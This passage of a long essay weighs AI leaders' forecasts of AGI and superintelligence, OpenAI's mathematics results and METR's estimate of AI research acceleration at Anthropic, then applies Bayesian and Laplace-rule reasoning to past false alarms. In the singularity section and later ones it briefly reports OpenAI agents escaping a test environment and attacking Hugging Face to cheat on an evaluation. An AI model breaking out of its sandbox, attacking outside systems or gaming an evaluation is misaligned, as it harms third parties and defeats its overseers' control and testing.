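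Mowshowitz's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* pointed out how much these predictions depend on vague terms. A generous reader could have found a novel insight in some program's output years earlier, and factory robots have done tasks in the real world for decades. The 2026 prediction about novel insights came true even on a strict reading, because AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics that year. The prediction about robots has a year left. Google DeepMind reported in November 2026 that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models had packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

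Altman's claim about the takeoff is harder to check. He wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Any exponential curve looks this way from every point on it. If a quantity doubles every year, the next year's gain always equals the current level. So the shape of the curve can't show that a takeoff began in 2025 rather than decades earlier or later.

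By July 2026, Sam Altman was blunter. He told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A few days earlier, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk also said, "We are in the Singularity." Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed, saying the agents had not set their own goals or shown that they could sustain themselves, and OpenAI had been able to shut them down.

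Jackson doesn't consider smarter-than-human intelligence sufficient for the singularity, since a machine could far surpass people and still work only on the tasks they gave it. Altman sets a lower standard, because in his account the singularity can begin while daily life looks normal and people remain in charge. They could therefore agree on every fact about the break-in and still disagree about whether the singularity had arrived.

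On the day of the US order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence", AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A company can now mention superintelligence in its compliance documents without claiming that any of its systems is unusually intelligent.

Collections of leaders' quotations can introduce errors. An online list by Lockwood has Altman claiming in 2024 that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally. Altman wrote this on Reddit in September 2023 and soon added that he was joking. *When will the singularity happen?* (Clark, 2025), a post on a futurist mailing list, quotes Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* with a sentence that is not in it, about AI perhaps having already surpassed human intelligence. Both mistakes make Altman sound bolder than he was. He did make a vaguer forecast in September 2024, that superintelligence was possibly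 "a few thousand days" away. Three thousand days from then is in December 2032.

### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, avoids the term AGI and calls the system he expects "powerful AI". His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* defines it as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could use a computer as a remote worker does and spend days or weeks on a task alone. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

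In January 2025 Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. That March, in a website post announcing its recommendations to the White House, Anthropic wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027." In the submission itself, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". If powerful AI arrives in 2029, only the website's forecast will have been wrong, because the submission gives an earliest date rather than an expected one.

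The website also lists four properties, which make it possible to check the prediction as the date arrives.

| Expected by late 2026 or early 2027 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Intellect that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Reached in parts of mathematics, less clearly in biology or engineering |
| Use of every interface open to a digital worker | Largely achieved |
| Autonomous work on complex tasks for hours, days or weeks | Achieved on some tasks, with frequent human help on others |
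| Control of laboratory equipment, robots and factories | Working in demonstrations, still unreliable |

The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that the best language model it tried succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes when controlling a simulated humanoid robot. Anthropic's prediction has not fully come true, but it has a few months left and is much closer to coming true than most researchers surveyed in 2023 would have expected.

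Amodei's best-known short-range forecast shows a similar pattern. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which didn't happen, at least across the software industry. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's own products. He seems to have foreseen what would happen at his company but overestimated how quickly the rest of the industry would follow.

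Amodei was more careful about dates in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away or "considerably further out", with a "decent chance" of the short timeline and a "very strong chance" of arrival within the next few years. In another essay that year, he wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "a year or two longer". These laws describe the observed tendency of AI to improve predictably as companies use more computing power.

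### Musk's moving date

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started its rival xAI, has repeatedly predicted the year when AI will be smarter than any single human. The anonymous archive AGIRecord quotes a 2020 *New York Times* interview in which he expected AI "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. In March 2024 he said "next year", according to *Elon Musk* (2024), a report by the Philippine newspaper *Inquirer*. A month later he said "probably around the end of next year", according to Morris's *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (2024). TelecomLive's *Elon Musk predicts big on AI* reports that he predicted 2026 on a podcast in 2025. At Davos in January 2026 he said "by the end of this year, and no later than next year", according to Crowdfund Insider's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Smarter Than Humanity by 2030* (2026).

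| Date of statement | AI smarter than any one person | AI smarter than everyone combined |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | By 2025 | |
| March 2024 | 2025 | 2029 |
| April 2024 | End of 2025 | |
| 2025 | 2026 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 |

The 2025 deadline passed without such a machine, on any ordinary reading. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model that summer, could not reliably form long-term memories. Between April 2024 and January 2026, a span of 21 months, Musk postponed his main date by 12 months, so the predicted wait shrank from about 20 months to 11. If his outer limit of 2027 is the real forecast, he postponed the date by 24 months and the wait grew slightly. AI is already better than nearly everyone at proving theorems but worse than nearly everyone at unfamiliar physical chores, and Musk has never named a test, so the end of 2026 will not settle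 the matter either.

Other leaders with access to unreleased models gave much later dates. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI to start to emerge between 2030 and 2035, and in 2024 the head of the Chinese company Baidu said it was more than ten years away. Such access may help people predict what the next model will do, but these leaders did not agree even on the decade in which AGI would arrive.

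### From the Erdős problems to Navier–Stokes

Claims about mathematics are easier to check. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks these problems, hundreds of which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on his site meant only that he personally did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers containing the answers. Weil deleted the post.

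A few days before Weil's post, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had correctly described a similar result as an impressive literature search. Someone at the company therefore already understood what such results showed. The false claim appeared when an executive retold a researcher's finding and took the label "open" to mean unsolved.

Eleven months later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The question is whether the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow reaches infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem statement allows. *Live Science* reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, equivalent to about a century of continuous work by one agent.

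A computer checked the proof. For such a check, the prover writes every step in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Readers don't have to trust the company or understand the argument to accept the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but a statement is far shorter than a proof, and many mathematicians can read it.

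Checking the proof could not settle who deserved the credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the theorem is still true, but the proof would be weaker evidence of what the agents could discover without help.

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Readers could not have calculated that rate if OpenAI had announced only the successes. According to *Retraction Watch*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

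Three of the 722 papers (0.4%) failed on the first day. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check. People have to read the other 400 or so, which is slow, and they may find more errors. Even so, the checked papers alone would be an extraordinary result.

AI did original mathematics within a year of the Erdős episode, so it was a mistake to conclude from the episode that AI could not. Bloom had refuted a claim about GPT-5, and his objection did not apply to later models.

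### A research intern, by OpenAI's own measurements

OpenAI has also set targets for automating its own research. On a livestream in October 2025, Altman said "we think it is plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as adding that the proposed system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI".

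On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal, "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had itself set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

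As evidence, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. But this figure measures running time, so an agent that runs for eight hours and fails still counts as a full workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* says the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

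In the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex, so a task of several days probably needs a good deal. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. This fits the description of an intern, who also needs supervision. The target was modest, and OpenAI hit it on time by a reasonable reading. The evidence isn't enough to tell whether a stricter outside examiner would have agreed.

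### Anthropic's acceleration

Better AI interns matter to the longer history because they could set off Good's feedback loop. To support the claim that AI was speeding up their research, companies first cited figures about their own staff. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what each researcher achieves. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, an eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in work done. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

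Surveys of staff have been weaker evidence. Anthropic reported that employees thought its Mythos model made them four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what question employees had been given and how long they had spent answering it. Such estimates can be wrong. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers using the AI tools of that time believed they had worked about 20% faster when they had worked 19% slower.

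METR then examined Anthropic more closely, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

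The public part of the case uses an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic understated its older scores or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

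METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have made research about 1.7 times as fast if the causes multiply, or 1.8 times if they add. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stressed that METR had no decisive evidence about the cause.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its main conclusions, and it described the redacted evidence in general terms. It also acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

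METR's testimony is more credible because the acceleration was greater than its team expected. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for Good's loop.) Mowshowitz also notes that, apart from one jump at Mythos, the acceleration is hard to see in public models and becomes clear only when the data include models that Anthropic has not released.

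Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold in its amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. This is a much weaker claim than saying the acceleration had happened, and nobody outside the company can test it until those models exist.

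METR was readier than Anthropic to say that the acceleration had already begun. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had been crossed too. Anthropic passed up several chances to claim faster progress, which suggests that it was not only trying to exaggerate.

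### Who gains from a bold claim

AI companies need enormous sums of money, and a belief that superintelligence is near helps them raise it. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* reports that Altman announced the research-intern target on the day OpenAI completed a restructuring that opened new ways to raise capital. The company also described plans for $1.4 trillion of computing. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) complained that many of Altman's statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than attempts to think about the future. *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Altman repeated the claim to have built an intern in September 2026, he also said he had no timeline for selling shares to the public.

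Anthropic was preparing such a sale. That same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to slow down because he thought AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that Amodei's company was winning the race while telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. An industry-wide slowdown could help the leader stay ahead, and warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power.

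*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. These measures would bind Anthropic too, and would slow a leading company's work and cost it money. Amodei is therefore more likely to be sincerely worried than if he had only given interviews.

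In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its most advanced models, called Astra, after finding signs that they had dangerous hacking abilities. The computing power used to train and test Astra fell by 59% within a week, but researchers offset about 85% of that fall by running other models on the free machines.

The law also discourages exaggeration. American investors can sue a company over an important false statement in its S-1 without proving that it meant to deceive them, and the legal protection Congress gave corporate forecasts in 1995 does not cover a first sale of shares to the public. Investors can also sue over a risk the company failed to mention. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had reason to avoid promising too much and to warn about anything that might happen. A statement that the company expects dramatic acceleration satisfies both concerns, so its appearance in the S-1 is only modest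 evidence that the acceleration is real.

OpenAI also has legal reasons for caution. In November, California sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Some people dismissed the attack as a marketing stunt, but OpenAI could have gotten publicity in less expensive ways.

### AI as a normal technology

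A sceptic can accept all of OpenAI's proofs and METR's estimate and still doubt that life is about to change as the leaders predict. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for such doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They called AI "normal" because they expected people to adopt it gradually and remain in control of it, though they considered it important enough to compare with electricity and the internet.

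"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates inventing AI methods from making useful products and from the slow process by which people and organisations change to use them. Company announcements are mostly about invention, but economic change depends on adoption. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

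Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that tests can mislead. Passing the bar exam does not show that a language model can do a lawyer's job, much of which no exam measures. Their example from medicine is a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution and regulation to keep adoption slow where mistakes can kill, however capable the models become.

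They doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept. People have always extended their abilities with tools, so they think the fair comparison is between an AI and people who use AI. They made more definite predictions than most sceptics, saying that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think the limit in such tasks is the unpredictability of the world, not the weakness of human brains.

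Some of the 2026 evidence fits their view well. Even at OpenAI, where enthusiasm for agents was very high, people still set the priorities and corrected the agents during most of the longer tasks. Amodei's prediction about programming was right for Anthropic but too early for everywhere else, as we would expect if adoption is slow.

The best reply is that AI research has almost none of the barriers they describe. An AI laboratory needs no regulator's permission to let its own model write code, and its staff are eager to try. In under eight months, the median OpenAI researcher went from modest use of agents to using hundreds of dollars' worth a day. If METR is right that AI has nearly doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, the feedback loop can run inside a few companies while hospitals and law firms change slowly. Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project also objected in a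 2025 response that doctors, lawyers and programmers often start using chatbots without waiting for their employers to reorganise.

The Hugging Face attack suggests a further problem. Slow adoption limits how quickly AI can transform an industry, but it doesn't protect companies that never bought the product from agents that break in. Still, the agents were pursuing a task people had given them, and people shut them down, so Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that humans kept control.

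The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. In a joint article of November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several "AI 2027" authors agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built strong AGI, which would not be normal if companies deployed it soon. They also agreed that models would probably soon master most existing benchmarks while still failing at some mundane tasks. They therefore mainly disagree about how soon strong AGI will come, and slow adoption of AI by hospitals and law firms is weak evidence about that.

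### What separated the claims that held

OpenAI made both the false claim about the Erdős problems and the true one about Navier–Stokes. It wanted investors and attention both times, so readers could not have used its motives or reputation to tell which claim to believe. But OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof, and anyone with the right software could check it. For the Erdős claim, Weil had offered a count of solved problems and a label from a website, and the person who wrote the label refuted the claim by explaining what the label meant.

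Predictions did better when the speaker named a modest event and a date in advance. OpenAI's prediction of an AI research intern and Altman's prediction of "novel insights" did this, and both came true on time. Musk gave a date for AI smarter than any human but no test for it, and he later changed the date. The claim that the singularity has arrived had neither a date nor a test, so no check could confirm or refute it. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code failed, but it was specific enough for readers to see by how much.

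Giving independent evaluators access helped when a company could not publish what was being checked. METR's estimate has a wide range and an unpublished basis, but it is more informative than the staff surveys it replaced because METR could compare several kinds of internal data and held no shares in the company.

These checks work best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often tell whether an answer is right. Automatic checking also lets companies train models most effectively in those fields, by rewarding millions of correct answers. AI's confirmed successes therefore come disproportionately from the work it does best, and they may overstate its ability to run a clinic or judge which research is worth doing. Even technical work is becoming harder to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the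 abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

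## How much past false alarms should lower belief in a new one

When readers of MetaFilter discussed *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay in which Yudkowsky argued that nobody would get a clear warning before AGI arrived, one of them objected that AI "has been ten years away for much longer than I have been alive". Written out in steps, the argument behind that objection is:

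1. Since the 1950s, many people have said that machines as intelligent as humans would come soon.
2. Every such prediction whose date has passed was wrong.
3. A new announcement is one more prediction of the same kind.
4. The new announcement is therefore probably wrong too.

The conclusion may well be true, since most five-year periods probably won't contain an event that can happen only once. But the argument doesn't show how much the earlier failures should change anyone's estimate, and it assumes that all announcements are equally well supported.

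### What an announcement is worth

Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence will arrive within five years, and then hears someone announce that it will. Out of 1,000 such periods, superintelligence would arrive in 100, and someone would announce that it was coming in 99 of those. Someone would also announce it in 810 of the 900 periods in which it doesn't arrive. Superintelligence would therefore arrive in 99 of the 909 periods with an announcement, so the person should raise their estimate from 10% to about 11%.

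The likelihood ratio here is 99% divided by 90%, or 1.1, so the announcement raises the probability only slightly. Past false alarms make a new alarm nearly uninformative, but they don't turn it into evidence that superintelligence is far away. It would be such evidence only if people made announcements more often when superintelligence was far off than when it was near. This is possible, because Winston said AI laboratories exaggerated most when money was short. If somebody announced superintelligence in 80% of the periods when it was near and 90% of the periods when it was not, an announcement would lower the probability from 10% to 9%.

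The history of AI helps estimate only one of these figures, the 90% chance that someone will announce imminent superintelligence when it is not imminent. Even that is a guess, because people published few dated predictions between 1971 and 1992. If the true figure were 70%, an announcement would raise the probability of imminent superintelligence from 10% to about 14%, so an exact count of false alarms would not change much. Nobody can use history to estimate the 99% chance of an announcement when superintelligence is imminent, because no period has yet ended in superintelligence.

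Now suppose a kind of evidence appears in 50% of the periods when superintelligence is near and in 5% of the others. It appears in 50 periods when superintelligence is near and 45 when it is not, so seeing it raises the probability that superintelligence is near from 10% to about 53%. It is absent from half the periods when superintelligence is near, but it is far stronger evidence than an announcement because it rarely appears in the other periods.

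It is hard to know in advance what evidence deserves figures like these. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky points out that AI's first impressive feats tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When Deep Blue won at chess, people learned mainly that a machine could play great chess without much general ability. He took AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go in 2016, more seriously because its methods were less specific to the game.

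A sceptic can take this reasoning too far. *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models* objects to people who respond to every impressive result by deciding that the problem was easy. Someone who expects AGI later whenever a prediction fails, but never sooner when AI does something surprising, can revise their forecast in only one direction. This is a mistake because the possible revisions to a good forecast, weighted by how likely they are, should average to zero in advance.

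### Why every prediction has failed so far

Until AGI exists, every predicted arrival date that has passed must have been wrong. The same was true of powered flight the day before the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

Failed predictions of AGI add no evidence about the technology beyond the fact that it does not exist yet. If a hundred people predicted AGI by 2000, a sceptic should count their failures as one piece of evidence about AGI, not a hundred, because each shows only that there was no AGI in 2000.

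The event can remain plausible after failed predictions, but the people who predicted it should lose credibility according to how confident they were. Suppose one forecaster gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving in each of five successive five-year periods, and another gave it 20% each time. The chance of AGI not arriving in any of the five periods would be 1 in 100,000 if the first forecaster's probabilities were right, and about one in three if the second's were. If it didn't arrive, the first should therefore lose nearly all credibility and the second hardly any. A method that produced confident dates that failed should also lose credibility, even when someone else uses it.

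Predictions that a technology is far away can also be badly wrong, even when they come from people who are close to building it. Yudkowsky's examples are Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and Enrico Fermi, who was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi oversaw the first such reaction three years later. Yudkowsky chose these cases because they are striking, so they can't show how often experts make this mistake.

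### When "always twenty years away" is correct

A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's essay describes someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 just before the winning roll, because earlier rolls don't affect later ones. Similarly, the expected wait for a single radioactive atom to decay stays the same however long a physicist has already waited.

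If AGI depended on a lucky insight with a 5% chance of occurring each year, an honest forecaster would have given an expected wait of twenty years in 1960 and in 1990, and would give the same answer the year before the insight came. The forecast would be correct each time, even though repeating it would look foolish to anyone who remembered the earlier ones.

This defence works only if the forecaster has good reason to believe the 5% figure. An event with a 5% chance of occurring each year has less than a 3% chance of not occurring for seventy years. If the yearly chance is 2%, which means an expected wait of fifty years, that rises to about 24%. Seventy years without AGI are therefore almost nine times as likely under the lower figure. Someone who has been saying "twenty years" since 1956 should by now suspect that the yearly chance is below 5%.

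A forecaster whose method implies a fixed date cannot use this defence. If he projects that computers will match the brain in 2010, and assumes that this is enough for AGI, the expected wait should shrink by a year every year. If 2010 passes without AGI, something in the method was wrong. When Moravec moved his dates, he said what he had changed. Musk has moved his without publishing a method, so nobody can tell whether he has new reasons for the new dates.

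### Seventy years without success

A person who doesn't know the yearly chance can estimate it from the failures. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to do this for someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen every day so far. He treated every possible daily chance of a sunrise as equally likely at the start, then updated after each one. After *N* sunrises, the chance of another is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), and the chance of a first failure is 1/(*N* + 2).

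AI researchers have not produced AGI in the seventy years since the Dartmouth meeting of 1956. Laplace's rule gives them a 1/72 chance, or 1.4%, of succeeding in the next year, and a 10/81 chance, or about 12%, of succeeding in the next ten. The chance reaches 50% only over the next 71 years. That period grows by one year for every year without AGI, so a person who knew nothing else would be right to keep moving the date back.

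*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) found two faults in using the rule this way. It gives researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is absurdly high for such an ambitious project. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit. Counting in months raises it to 99%, and counting in two-year periods lowers it to 83%. The unit matters much less now, since all three versions give about 12% for the next ten years.

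Davidson kept the updating and replaced the starting point. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in *N*, then after *n* failed years the chance for the next year is 1 in *N* + *n*, at the speed of learning he prefers. Carried forward to 2026, his formula gives these results:

| Chance of AGI in the first year of research | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures | Chance in the next ten years |
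|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 (Davidson's central figure) | 1 in 370 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 0.9% |

Under Laplace's rule, seventy years of failure reduce the estimated yearly chance of success to a thirty-sixth of its starting value, but they reduce Davidson's central estimate by only about a fifth. Someone who always thought AGI would take centuries has learned little from its absence so far. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI is not strong evidence against its arriving by 2036. In his framework, a probability below about 5% for AGI by that year has to come mainly from believing, before research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

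Davidson based the starting point on comparisons with other kinds of project. For example, he listed eleven ambitious technologies that scientists had deliberately set out to develop, and the median one took 75 years. He calls all of these arguments "fairly weak".

He also measured effort in ways other than years. Counting years gave a central estimate of a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting researchers' work gave 8%, and counting computing power gave 15%, because both were growing so fast that the next decade would contain a large share of all the effort ever made. His overall estimate was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

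Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that Davidson's model treats research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. A commenter on the article called this useless because no identifiable event in the history of AI was a "first trial". Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic. He compared his results with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades the results were within a factor of two of each other.

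A bigger limitation is that both Laplace's rule and Davidson's method leave out how close researchers are to AGI. Davidson imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956 and learns only how much AI research is done each year and that AGI does not yet exist. In 2026 this person would not know that AI had proved famous theorems, or that it still needed help with long research tasks. Davidson acknowledges that some people consider such facts the most important evidence.

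His result is therefore best used as a starting probability. If that probability is 2.6% for the next ten years, an announcement with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 raises it to 2.9%, while evidence with a ratio of 10 raises it to 21%. Two people who accept the same evidence can still disagree widely if one starts at 1% and the other at 12%.

A comment on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines* argues for a much earlier date from the growth of interest in the subject. If the number of people who wonder when AI will arrive keeps doubling until it does, about half of them will live within one doubling of its arrival, so a person who wonders about it today is probably close to it too. But someone could have made this argument with equal confidence in 1965, when interest was also growing. The comment also assumes that the growth stops when AI arrives, and gives no reason why interest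 could not double several more times before then.

### Coffee and other false alarms

Some people argue more loosely, from false alarms that have nothing to do with AI. In *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander responds to the argument, made in a social media thread, that fears about AI are mistaken because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe. Alexander replies that people have also worried about things that did happen, and have failed to worry about others, such as leaded petrol, until these had done great harm.

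He looks for a better version of the argument. The coffee story may be meant to remind readers of many other needless panics, but then the argument needs evidence that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers, and nobody has counted them. Or the story may be a sample from all the things people have ever feared. A sample is informative only if it wasn't chosen for being a false alarm, and the coffee story plainly was.

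Alexander finds the same fault on his own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That shows that an eminent scientist can be wrong about what is impossible, which everyone already knew. (Alexander adds that the fears about coffee were not even silly. Kings had worried that coffee houses would breed revolution, and they did.)

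A sceptic can rightly answer that predictions of AGI are much more relevant to AGI than coffee is. Alexander's reply is weaker against the AI record than against the coffee story, because the same field has been predicting the same kind of machine for seventy years, sometimes by the same methods. But the comparison is now so close that there is no need to argue by analogy. Laplace's rule and Davidson's priors already take those seventy years into account. If each year counts as one trial, they give AGI a chance of between about 1% and 12% over the next ten years, depending on the starting point.

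### Whether there will be a clear sign

In his essay, Yudkowsky responds to people who accept that AGI may come but want better evidence before acting. He argues that evidence good enough to convince everyone will never arrive. He starts with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which smoke began to fill a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time.

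Yudkowsky thinks the students stayed because they were afraid of looking foolish. In his view, a fire alarm helps mainly by letting everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. Smoke under the door is often better evidence of a fire than an alarm, but people can argue about what the smoke means. He expects them to be able to argue in the same way about every sign of AGI short of AGI itself.

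He also doubts that experts who call AGI distant have a way of knowing that. At a conference where most of a panel of leading researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80% or 90% on a test of common sense in which the machine has to work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, the best score on that test jumped to about 70%.

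If experts say AGI is "decades away" both when it is distant and when it is two years off, their statements have a likelihood ratio close to 1, as the announcements do. But Yudkowsky's argument also applies to predictions that AGI will arrive soon. He says nobody can time such an event more than a year or two ahead, which supports uncertainty about the date but gives no reason to think AGI is close.

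Grace (2021) gives the strongest answer to Yudkowsky's essay. She points out that fire alarms often fail to do what he describes. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. She thinks concern usually spreads because evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for the next person. *Beyond fire alarms*, a summary of her argument, lists climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons among the dangers that people came to take seriously without a single moment of alarm.

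Events since then support parts of both accounts. Yudkowsky imagined that shortly before AGI, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI can now do both, and informed people still disagree about whether AGI is near, as he expected. But the heads of AI companies now discuss the danger openly, which fits Grace's account better than his, in which people stay silent until the end. If she is right, people can raise their estimates and add precautions gradually, without waiting for a sign that settles the question.

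### Forecasts from biology

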